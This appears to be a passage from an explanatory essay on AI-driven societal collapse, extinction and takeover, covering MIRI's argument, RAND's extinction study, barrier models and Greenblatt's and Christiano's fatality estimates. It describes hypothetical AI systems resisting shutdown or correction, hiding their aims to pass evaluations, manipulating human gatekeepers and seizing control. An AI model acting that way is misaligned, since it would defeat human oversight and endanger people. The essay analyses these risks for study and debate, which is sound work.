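- Diffusion of responsibility: many people build or use the AI, and nobody in particular is accountable for the result.
- Bigger than expected: the developers did not expect the AI to affect society much, as when a research prototype leaks from a laboratory.
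- Worse than expected: the developers wanted a large effect, but it turns out to be harmful.
- Wilful indifference: the developers allow harm as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence.
- Criminal weaponisation: criminals use AI to do harm.
- State weaponisation: governments use it in war or to oppress people.

Of the AI risks Critch and Russell describe, only criminal and state weaponisation require anyone to intend harm. In one of their stories about diffuse responsibility, employers use a free algorithm to predict from available data whether job applicants are likely to be arrested. People who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some turn to crime, which makes the predictions look accurate. Courts struggle to ban the algorithm because the data are public. Punishing one employer would not help much, since the harm comes from thousands of employers making the same choice.

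This is a good example of a harm that could accumulate without anyone noticing in time, but it is not evidence that such harms would grow large enough to bring down a society. Many of the harms in the taxonomy would fall far short of that.

### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, a series of technology failures led some people to fear that such disruption would become normal. Microsoft's email and other workplace services failed worldwide on 11 November. Two days later, the US Federal Aviation Administration halted flights nationwide for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase had banking delays on 16 November, and on 17 November Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency all had problems.

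Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies maintained there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyber attack caused them. A separate cyber attack did breach an unclassified CIA system.

The failures inside each organisation were closely linked. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) describes Microsoft's preliminary findings. A July update contained a bug that could exhaust a server's processor and memory. Load tests missed it because they focused on weaker machines, and the bug was worse on powerful ones. In November, Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, switched to servers that also carried email. An unrelated problem had already put nearly 14% of the servers out of action. When one server froze, its traffic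 moved to another, where the bug struck again. Over 80% of the servers had stopped responding within two hours. As servers came back online, the waiting traffic overwhelmed them again.

The FAA's failure also started small and spread. According to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), a technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, installed a router on a faulty fibre-optic line even though the router was having trouble configuring itself. The router flooded the network with messages, and radar and communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights. The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router and said it had made similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*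 (2026) calls the bad installation the preliminary root cause.

Both cases are good evidence that a local fault can spread quickly through a network and that backup arrangements can help it spread, but neither is evidence that AI causes such faults. Microsoft said AI and AI agents did not cause its outage, and the FAA's explanation involves only a router, a cable and a human decision.

The NSA's outage is indirectly connected to AI. In October, governments and companies rushed to fix two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. AI agents helped uncover the flaws, apparently before any attacker found them, according to ABC News' *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (2026). The FBI advised operators to take their websites offline if they could not update them immediately. In November, PHP patches disrupted the NSA's internal classified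 network for three days, according to Matishak's *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not come back up as expected.

AI's part in this is less clear than the headlines suggest. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, traces one of the two flaws to a 2024 security audit. PHP's engineers had argued for months about how to fix it without breaking other software, and the flaws drew serious attention only after AI companies reviewed the code in August 2026. Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, wrote on the second day of the NSA's outage that it was still unknown whether AI or people had found the vulnerability involved.

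Even if AI did find it, the outage was a side effect of making the network safer. The PHP flaws could have let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. Fixing them may have been worth a few days of disruption, in which case AI would have made the NSA more resilient.

The outages support the accumulative hypothesis only if earlier failures made later ones more likely or harder to repair, and there is little sign that they did. Microsoft's bug dated from July, and technicians first tried and failed to install the FAA's router on 21 October, three weeks before Microsoft's outage. News coverage may also have exaggerated the pattern, since a fault in Marriott's sign-in page would probably have attracted little attention in a quieter week.

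Grantham-Philips and colleagues also quote Raj Rajarajan, a cybersecurity researcher in London, who expects more incidents as AI adoption accelerates because much of today's infrastructure was not designed for AI's computing demands. His forecast is plausible but does not explain the November failures.

### Whether the accumulative hypothesis can be tested

A sceptic could object that the accumulative hypothesis fits anything that happens. An outage can be read as accumulating harm and a recovery as a pause, since Kasirzadeh's diagram includes local recoveries on the way to collapse. The closest objection she considers is that the model is too complex and unpredictable to be useful. She replies that the complexity makes it more realistic. She calls for monitoring to find early warning signs and for computer simulations to validate and refine the hypothesis.

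In her reply, Kasirzadeh defends the hypothesis as a guide to research. She leaves where the critical thresholds lie to other work, and accepts that researchers still need to build and validate models of the feedback loops. But a realistic model can still be impossible to refute, and without a threshold or a time limit, no period of stability counts against the hypothesis.

Research on tipping points suggests a way to make it testable. Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, explain that systems approaching certain kinds of threshold recover more slowly from small shocks. In the simplest model, the remaining effect of a shock after time t is

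x(t) = x₀e^(−λt),

where x₀ is the initial effect and λ is the rate of recovery. If λ falls from 0.5 to 0.1 per day, the time it takes for the effect to shrink to about 37% of its original size rises from two days to ten. At the threshold λ reaches zero, and the system no longer recovers.

If AI is weakening resilience, societies should take longer to recover from comparable outages, market crashes and disinformation campaigns as they use more AI. Trouble in one area should also cause more trouble in others. If recovery times stayed level or fell over a decade of rapid AI adoption, that would be substantial evidence against the hypothesis. The November outages cannot show whether it is true, because they differed too much from one another and one month is too short to show a trend. Slow recovery could also have other causes, such as ageing equipment, and some systems collapse without warning.

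### What past collapses suggest about recovery

Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without causing extinction or permanent ruin. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19 as a local crisis that rapidly became global. This is a good reason to expect a modern collapse to spread further, but not to expect it to be permanent, since economies recovered from the pandemic even though it disrupted them almost everywhere.

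History gives some grounds for optimism. Tainter attributed collapse to diminishing returns. Societies solve problems by adding officials, specialists and rules, and each addition tends to use more resources and achieve less than the last. Eventually a simpler society may suit many people better, so collapse can save resources. Kemp likewise argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that many ordinary people were better off after unequal and oppressive states fell. Most of them already knew how to produce their own food.

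A modern collapse would probably leave many survivors. Luisa Rodriguez (2020) considered disasters of different sizes in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* She thought extinction within a generation or so fairly unlikely even if 99.99% of humanity died, leaving about 800,000 people, with badly damaged infrastructure and a temporarily extreme climate. Her estimate covers only survival, and a population can survive for thousands of years without rebuilding an industrial economy.

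Haydn Belfield (2023) argues in *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* that even a collapse from which people recover could be an existential catastrophe, if what they rebuild is permanently much worse than what they might have had. Whether people could rebuild at all depends largely on what they still know and what materials they can reach.

Societies that collapse can lose knowledge for a long time. After the palace states of Mycenaean Greece fell around 1200 BC, the Greeks stopped writing for roughly four centuries, then adapted an alphabet from the Phoenicians. Survivors of a collapse today would have far more books than the Mycenaeans had clay tablets, and would know that engines, vaccines and electricity are possible. Books are less help with skills that people learn by practice. Making advanced computer chips, for example, requires thousands of specialists and suppliers, so a few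 surviving engineers could not do it.

Ord argues that rebuilding would be easier than building civilisation the first time, because survivors would inherit domesticated plants and animals and could reuse metal from the ruins of cities. William MacAskill (2022) is more worried about energy, and warns in *What We Owe the Future* that survivors may find it harder to industrialise again if people have already burned the easily accessible coal. These arguments are compatible, since people might recover farming, towns and metalworking fairly quickly but take much longer to regain an industrial economy.

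### Why history may mislead

Past collapses were regional, so neighbouring societies could trade with the survivors, take in refugees or pass on lost skills, as the Phoenicians did. Tainter thought a single modern nation could no longer collapse in the old way, because a rival would absorb it or other states would support it. He thought the next collapse would be global, which would leave no outside society to help.

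In his BBC article, Kemp compared civilisation to a badly built ladder whose rungs fall away as people climb. A short fall is survivable, but a fall from high enough is fatal. Most people in rich countries no longer know how to grow their own food, and a damaged climate could make simple farming harder. Collapsing states may also have nuclear or biological weapons, whereas earlier ones had swords and guns.

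The historical record is also biased, because if an earlier collapse had wiped out humanity, no one would be here to study it. People's recovery from every past collapse is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, especially about disasters larger than any they have experienced.

There is no precedent for a collapse in which AI systems keep running. Most of today's AI would soon stop working, because data centres need electricity, cooling and replacement parts from the economy that had failed. Smaller models might keep running on solar-powered personal computers. They could help people diagnose illnesses or repair machinery, although survivors would have trouble catching the models' mistakes.

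In Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, however, AI systems maintain themselves. If they could also run power stations and make their own spare parts, they might outlast the institutions that built them. Such systems could restore water and electricity far faster than people could alone. They could also keep guarding factories and farmland after the owners had died, or keep fighting a war when no government remained to end it. Unlike people after the fall of Rome, survivors would then have to regain access to land and machinery that were still in use.

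## How AI could cause human extinction

Even a disaster that killed nearly everyone could leave survivors in many parts of the world. They would live in different climates, eat different foods and depend on machines to different degrees, and many would change how they lived once they understood the danger. Sienicki and Sienicki write that an argument that AI could cause human extinction must show why nobody stops the disaster and why survivors fail to hold out or adapt. Evidence that AI can break into networks or help make a weapon is not enough to show either.

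A disaster could reach the last survivors in only a few ways, according to Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). It could affect every place where people might live, as a nearby gamma-ray burst would. It could travel with people, as a disease does, though it would have to reach submarine crews and isolated peoples. Or someone could seek out every survivor, which the paper calls "agency risk". A disaster could also cause extinction indirectly, by ruining the environment people need or by removing an ability humanity needs to survive, so that it dies out centuries later.

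Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts worry that people could use powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it. In the best-known arguments that AI could cause extinction, people lose control of an AI system, which then either sets out to kill them or destroys their environment while pursuing some other goal.

### The deliberate route

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most forceful case that AI could cause human extinction. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, and Soares is its president. They think that if anyone uses anything like today's methods to build AI that surpasses people, the default result is that humans lose control of it (Hiscott, 2025, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*).

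*Capability.* The argument first requires AI that outperforms people at science, strategy and everything else that would matter in a conflict. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that progress will not stop at the human level. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding processors is easier than evolving a larger brain. AI that improves AI could also speed up its own progress. MIRI's example is AlphaGo Zero, which began with no knowledge of the board game Go and surpassed every human player in three days.

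Go is unusually easy to practise, however. A program can play millions of games against itself, and the winner of each is clear immediately, whereas experiments in biology or manufacturing take time and equipment no matter how fast the experimenter thinks. AI could still overtake people over a period of years, but a slower rise would give people longer to notice that something was wrong.

*Misaligned aims.* MIRI expects such a system to pursue goals, meaning only that it keeps steering the world towards some outcome when obstacles arise. Stockfish, a chess program, does this without any feelings about winning. MIRI argues that long, complicated tasks require this persistence, so companies that want AI to do such tasks will build it in.

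An AI's goals are likely to be wrong because developers do not write them. They adjust a neural network until its behaviour scores well in training, and the network may learn something that only happened to accompany high scores. MIRI compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and this produced a taste for sugar and fat, which once led people to nutritious food and now leads them to junk food. An AI could likewise give the right answers in an ethics test without having the values the test is meant to detect.

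On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host asked Soares why the helpfulness of ChatGPT and Claude should not give people hope, and Soares answered with the same analogy to evolution. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists an essay by Steven Byrnes that opposes using evolution as an analogy for how people will create advanced AI. One difference is that natural selection included no check on what people wanted, while developers can test a model, find a fault and retrain it. MIRI answers that this works only while a system is too weak to resist correction or hide its aims, so developers would have to get the first system strong enough to do so right on the first try. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones.

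*A reason to remove or ignore humans.* MIRI writes that if an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall is. People could also switch the AI off or change its goal, which would usually make the original goal harder to achieve. An AI that plans well therefore has a reason to stop them, even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival.

Some people hope that AI would keep humans because it found them useful or interesting. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares respond with the example of an AI that values symmetry. Human bodies are roughly symmetrical, but the same atoms could be made into many things that are more symmetrical. Even an AI that valued human symmetry in particular could get more of it by breeding people for symmetry and storing them using few resources,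 much as farmers who wanted eggs bred hens to lay more and put them in cages. They conclude that people would stay alive and well only if the AI cared about them at least a little.

This part of the argument gives more reason to expect an AI takeover than to expect extinction. An AI trying to stop people from interfering has to take away their power, which it might do by disarming or confining them. It has a reason to kill them only if doing so takes fewer resources or is safer than leaving them alive, or if it has a use for something they need to live.

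An AI without a body would need a way to act in the world. According to The Spectator, the book accepts that a new superintelligence would probably need people at first and might have to manipulate them. In 2002 Yudkowsky tested such manipulation by playing an AI locked in a box, with two hours of online chat to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. At least two gatekeepers did so, although they knew the AI was supposed to be dangerous. A role-playing game with almost nothing at stake is weak evidence of how real guards would behave, but it suggests that some people can be talked out of a simple rule.

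MIRI does not try to predict how a superintelligence would win, and denies that this uncertainty is a reason for optimism. Yudkowsky has long compared the problem to playing a much stronger chess player, whose victory is easier to predict than their moves. But both sides in chess start with equal forces. Even the chess engine Stockfish can lose to a good player if it starts without its queen, and an AI might start without factories, laboratories or an army. How well the comparison holds depends on what people have already connected the AI to when the conflict begins.

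Lawfare's reviewer considers the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* unproven because the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the book, say they did not mean the title to express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison.

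### The side-effect route

People could also die without any AI trying to kill them. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, also from the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say the most likely outcome is that an AI consumes the Earth for resources to pursue some other goal, wiping out humanity in the process.

*Instrumental Convergence* argues that a superintelligence would seek resources and better technology whatever it ultimately wanted, because both would help it get more of what it wanted. Suppose an AI controls machines that can build power stations, computers and more machines. It has a reason to keep expanding as long as expansion brings some benefit. Eventually its industry takes over farmland, alters the air or gives off more heat than crops and people can tolerate. Humans can live only within a narrow range of conditions, and an AI that did not need those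 conditions would have no reason of its own to maintain them.

People have driven many animals extinct as a side effect of activities such as clearing forests for farmland. But rats and pigeons thrive in cities, and people protect some species they could easily destroy. The comparison makes it believable that AI could drive humans extinct in the same way, but it doesn't show whether humans would be more like the animals that died out or the ones that survived.

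The side-effect route better explains how scattered survivors would die, since a change in the atmosphere would reach people on remote islands without anyone having to look for them. But it requires much greater physical power. The AI would need industry on a planetary scale that ran without human workers, and people would have to be unable to stop it while it grew. Since they would presumably notice, an account of this route must still explain how humans lost control.

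Whether an AI takeover would cause extinction also depends on how much the AI would lose by keeping the planet habitable. Replying to Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that an AI developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, but guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. He also estimated that killing humans would increase its resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. He put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%, though that could still leave survivors. A month's delay is short enough that an AI with even slight concern for human lives would accept it, but an AI with no such concern would have no reason to.

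### What RAND found

*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), written by Michael Vermeer for Scientific American, describes a study he led at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, on whether an AI could physically kill everyone. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove this. They considered only whether an AI could succeed in causing extinction, not whether it would try, and they did not count scenarios that ended in global catastrophe or societal collapse.

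RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined three means by which AI might cause extinction: nuclear weapons, pathogens and changes to the climate. It found no plausible way for AI to do so with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, there would be too few to strike everyone directly or contaminate all the farmland, and some people would probably survive the nuclear winter.

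The RAND team worried more about pathogens. Vermeer calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but in passages of the report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team says it could not determine whether a pandemic was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out. The main obstacle is that communities would isolate themselves, so an attacker would have to find and kill them in some other way.

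Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, even if they had to move towards the poles. Deliberately heating the planet with much more powerful greenhouse gases might make all of it uninhabitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat that might refute the team's hypothesis, but finds it unclear what AI would contribute.

RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

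- the objective of causing it;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection;
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

The team judged that an AI lacking any of these four would fail, though someone could plausibly create an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally. Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard for AI to cause human extinction, but that it is "not absurd" to say it could.

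Of the four requirements, the ability to operate without human maintainers is probably the most useful to watch. Today's AI would soon stop working without people to run its power stations and data centres, and any survivors would then be safe from it. An AI that planned ahead would therefore have a reason to wait until machines could do this work. That would take many capable robots, and people could see them spread. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". Robots already working in homes and warehouses would shorten the wait.

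RAND's finding that extinction requires intent applies only to the three means it examined, all of which involve someone attacking people or their environment. RAND did not study an AI-run industry that made the planet uninhabitable as it grew, so its results are not evidence against extinction as a side effect.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that the RAND study gives no reason why a future AI would limit itself to three means. The objection is fair, although nobody can assess a means that has not been described. The study's design could reveal a threat, but three people failing to find one would not establish safety.

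The Observatory's main objection is that an AI could take control before causing extinction. Conquerors rarely kill a whole population to gain control of it. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI might take control in a similar way and then, if extinction were its goal, bring it about by any means and over any length of time. The survivors whom RAND imagines in hiding would instead already be under the AI's control.

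That answers RAND's point about isolated communities, but only if the AI can first take control. The Dutch surrender after the bombing of Rotterdam is weak evidence that it can, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could bomb other cities. Under the Observatory's argument, the AI might also never choose to cause extinction, because it would lose one of the main reasons for killing people once they could no longer resist.

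### Multiplying the steps

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide the path to extinction into three stages. A catastrophe has to start, grow to a global scale and then kill everyone. At each stage there is a corresponding defence: people can prevent the catastrophe, respond before it spreads, or survive it. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g is the chance that it becomes global if it starts, and e is the chance that it kills everyone if it becomes global. With invented values of 10%, 20% and 5%, the chance of extinction is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

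Extinction can be much less likely than a global catastrophe. On these figures, there is a 2% chance of a global catastrophe, but humanity would survive 95% of such catastrophes, so the chance of extinction is 0.1%. Halving any one of the three numbers halves the risk of extinction. Raising humanity's chance of surviving a catastrophe from 95% to 97.5% would therefore reduce that risk as much as halving the chance of a catastrophe.

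A war or an epidemic can run out of victims while some people survive, for example because they have fled to an island. An intelligent agent might notice these survivors, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that it could anticipate plans for survival and act against them. In one of their examples, an AI improves rapidly and unexpectedly, then kills humans to stop them from interfering with its objectives. The abilities that let it get past efforts to prevent the disaster would also help it defeat the human response and find the survivors.

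Suppose that the 10% chance of a catastrophe consists of a 9% chance of an accident and a 1% chance that a highly capable AI sets out to kill everyone. One accident in nine becomes global, and the AI's attack always does. The chance of a global catastrophe is then 1% + 1%, or 2%, as before. But half of these catastrophes now involve an agent that is trying to finish the job. If it succeeds 80% of the time, while global accidents kill everyone only once in a thousand times, the chance of extinction is

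(1% × 80%) + (1% × 0.1%) ≈ 0.8%.

This is eight times the earlier answer because e is now about 40% instead of 5%, while c and g have not changed. The formula is still correct, but applying the 5% for disasters in general to those that got past the first two defences would be a mistake, because a capable agent causes a disproportionate share of them. The new answer depends on invented figures just as heavily as the earlier one. If the chance of such an agent were one in a million, including it would hardly affect the total.

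Sienicki and Sienicki warn against judging safety by the proportion of catastrophes humanity would survive, and the same numbers illustrate why. Preventing every accident in the example would make the world safer by cutting the chance of a global catastrophe from 2% to 1%. Yet the proportion humanity would survive would fall from about 60% to 20%, because only the AI's attacks would remain.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model how the defences affect one another. One defence can weaken or strengthen another. Travel restrictions during an epidemic might delay research on a treatment, but they might also make it harder for an attacker to reach isolated people.

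### The barriers that would have to fail

Sienicki and Sienicki look more closely at what stands between a misaligned AI and an existential catastrophe. Applied to extinction, their analysis has six barriers:

- Alignment fails if the system does not respect the aims or limits its designers intended.
- Evaluation fails if testers miss a dangerous ability, or if managers disregard an accurate warning.
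- Containment fails if the system can affect the outside world in dangerous ways. Operators may simply grant it broad access because that is convenient.
- Governance fails if, for example, a company recognises the danger but releases the system because it expects a competitor to do so.
- Intervention fails if people notice too late, cannot find every part of the process, or dare not shut down a system that runs essential services.
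- Preservation fails if the people, food and knowledge left after the catastrophe are not enough to keep anyone alive.

The last barrier against collapse would include rebuilding, which could begin long after the disaster. Nobody can rebuild after extinction, so the last barrier against extinction has to work while the disaster is still happening.

Which barriers fail depends on the cause. If a person asks an AI to help kill everyone and it obeys, it has done what its user intended, so a test for hidden aims would find nothing. The ability to intervene and restrictions on access would matter much more. A dangerous system may also get past one barrier but be stopped by the next, as when a model with the wrong aims has no access to anything important.

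Sienicki and Sienicki caution against assuming that the six barriers fail independently. An AI that concealed its aims during testing would pass the evaluation. Because of the good result, its operators might then give it more access and a regulator might approve it, so a single deception would have weakened three barriers. A shelter that relied on the same communications network as the emergency services could fail along with them. The protection therefore depends on how much the barriers have in common, which is harder to find out than how many there are.

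Sienicki and Sienicki separate observed mechanisms from plausible extrapolations, and both from existential outcomes. AI systems that use tools and carry out long tasks are an observed mechanism. It is a plausible extrapolation that such systems might one day escape effective control. It is a further step to say they could then kill every human, and no experiment can test this directly. Researchers can still measure how often overseers detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time and how often they stop it. These measurements help estimate c and g in the three-stage formula, but they are much less useful for estimating e, the number most specific to extinction.

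### Objections to the extinction argument

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), the science writer Ball argues that the real counter-argument concerns how the question is framed and has little to do with probabilities. He says the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding. Journalists then assume that the people who make the technology know best whether it will kill everyone.

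Ball is right that building AI does not make someone an authority on extinction. A person who trains language models may have no special knowledge of how epidemics spread or how isolated communities survive. But the source of an argument does not determine whether its premises are true. Yudkowsky and Soares, who also make the argument, work outside the AI companies and want governments to stop those companies from building superintelligence.

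In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) treats risk as the product of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it and how vulnerable that is. He argues that if AI helps someone make a deadly virus, the direct hazard is the virus, and whether such a virus is possible is a question for biologists. If it is possible, someone might eventually make it without AI, in which case AI would only have made it happen sooner. Benthall finds it odd that such scenarios lead people to worry about AI instead of demanding better public health or nuclear disarmament.

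This argument is largely persuasive for human misuse, although it matters if AI brings the danger forward while vaccines and surveillance are still improving. It is less persuasive for the deliberate route, because an AI trying to kill everyone could choose among hazards, and protecting people against one might lead it to use another. The side-effect route involves no separate weapon.

Benthall again wants evidence from other sciences, this time on whether AI might dominate humanity, which he describes as volatile, diverse and resilient. He would look at the history of attempts at domination, who would pay to run the AI, and whether people could sabotage its supplies of energy and components. RAND's point about human maintainers suggests that such sabotage could work for now, but it would work less well against an AI that already ran its own power stations and factories.

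Others object that institutions will adapt. Sienicki and Sienicki take this objection seriously because aviation, medicine and nuclear energy all became safer as people set standards and created regulators. But much of that progress came from investigating accidents, and nobody could investigate an accident that killed everyone. Adaptation could prevent extinction only if people learned enough from smaller failures or acted before any occurred. The failures of weaker AI systems may provide those lessons, though MIRI doubts this.

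A related complaint is that no evidence could count against the extinction argument. The critiques listed by 80,000 Hours include an essay by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu called *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. No one could report extinction after it happened, but some of the argument's premises have observable consequences. The premise about misaligned aims would look weaker if developers learned to identify and set the aims of increasingly capable systems, and those systems continued to accept correction when they had a real opportunity to resist. MIRI could still reply that a superintelligence would behave differently from every earlier system. That may be true, but the more MIRI's case depends on this reply, the less anyone could test that case before a superintelligence existed.

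## AI takeover and loss of human control without extinction

An AI takeover and human extinction could each happen without the other. A misaligned AI might disarm people and then leave them alone, while an AI that obeyed every instruction might help someone who wanted to end humanity. The two events have separate probabilities, but people often combine them in a single "probability of doom", or p(doom).

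Axios reports that some people who quote a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. According to Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), the term typically means extinction within the 21st century. Comparing estimates can therefore be misleading. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's number is higher, but it could include disasters that most people survive, so he may think extinction is less likely than Hubinger does.

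### Christiano's separate estimates

In 2023, Paul Christiano gave separate estimates for several outcomes of "powerful AI", by which he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete. Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined the board of its nonprofit foundation in September 2026.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| – by AI systems that humans build | 15% |
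| – later, by smarter systems that those systems build | 7% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| – because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| – for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The totals overlap, since the 46% consists of the 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death from other causes, and 15% for mistakes such as creating a permanent dystopia. Outcomes in which most people survive account for 26 of those 46 percentage points, so 46% greatly overstates Christiano's probability of extinction. The 20% is only an upper limit on extinction within the ten years, because by "most" he meant more than half.

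Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance of a takeover that kills most people at 11%, which suggests that a takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing most people. The implied chance may be slightly higher, since the 11% leaves out later deaths. He warned against reading much precision into these numbers, which changed from day to day.

Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) gives a 4% risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control within a year, and 15% within three years. He treats death as a further step, writing that if people permanently lose control of superintelligence, "most people could die". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that by November Christiano thought the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. Some of the increase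 may come from the different wording, but Christiano also cited new evidence, including hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

In a lecture that month, he gave another figure, a chance of perhaps 20% that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from living normally, because they were "dead or enslaved" or because of collateral damage (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*). This figure covers too many outcomes to be an estimate of either takeover or deaths. According to *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026), he also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. That could be true even if much of humanity survived.

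### How many people a takeover would kill

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt works through how people might die if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power. He guesses that, in expectation, about 50% of the people alive at the time of such a takeover would die, and that the chance of extinction would be about 25%.

The 50% is an average, not a prediction that half of humanity would die. On Greenblatt's figures everyone dies in a quarter of cases, and in the remaining cases an average of about 35% of people die:

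(25% × 100%) + (75% × 35%) ≈ 51%.

His definition of death is broader than usual and includes changing people so drastically without their consent that they become someone else, for example by rewiring every brain to approve of the AI. He counts extinction if the takeover causes it within 300 years.

Greenblatt attributes most of the extinction risk, about 15 percentage points, to industrial expansion that makes the Earth uninhabitable. Killing people to win or keep power adds about 5 points. An AI that specifically wants to kill people, or do something to them that amounts to killing them, adds about 4. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so the breakdown is more useful for finding where people disagree than for its totals.

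### Why an AI in control might leave people alive

Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Sheltering people would take even fewer resources than preserving the natural world, so people might survive on a ruined planet.

If sparing humans takes so small a share of an AI system's resources, even very slight concern for them could be enough. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more than that on many things they hardly care about. He thinks AI systems could plausibly acquire some kindness, because they learn to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and because developers reward them for treating people well.

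An AI might also spare people because it needed human allies until it was secure, or because it expected to meet aliens who would reward it for keeping humans alive. It might also suspect that its victory was taking place in a simulation run by someone who would reward it for sparing them. Soares accepts that an AI might store scans of human brains to sell to aliens, but says most people would still regard the destruction of their bodies as death.

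Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85%, and the chance that such a motive is not enough to protect them from industrial expansion at about 20%. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the motive exists and is enough. One reader who commented on the notes put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10–15%, which would reduce the result to at most 12%. Much of the disagreement about whether a takeover would end in extinction therefore comes from the estimated chance that an AI has this motive, which nobody knows how to measure.

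### Why it might kill them anyway

During a takeover, a weak AI might carry out threats to make people surrender, or be unable to control them without killing many. Failed attempts could also kill people, especially if several AI systems tried. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Delaying a few days to keep people alive would matter very little to an AI with no competitor, but during a war it could decide who wins. Each AI might then strip the Earth as fast as it could, even if all of them would have preferred to spare people.

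*Side effects of industry.* In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares notes that an AI could kill people by enclosing the sun to collect its energy, which would freeze the Earth. An AI with a slight concern for humans might avoid this, but Greenblatt lists reasons why it might not. It might be so impatient that a month's delay seemed a large loss, or it might care too little about humans to get around to protecting them. People and organisations often neglect tasks that take little effort when those tasks matter only slightly to them.

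A superintelligence might kill humans to stop them from building another one that could threaten it. Soares argues that killing them would probably be easier than guarding against everything they might build. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make the threat from humans negligible using much less than a trillionth of its resources. His reply is convincing for an AI that already controls the world's factories and computers, but less so for one still fighting for them, because it might not have the resources to contain that threat.

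### Soares's reply on slight concern

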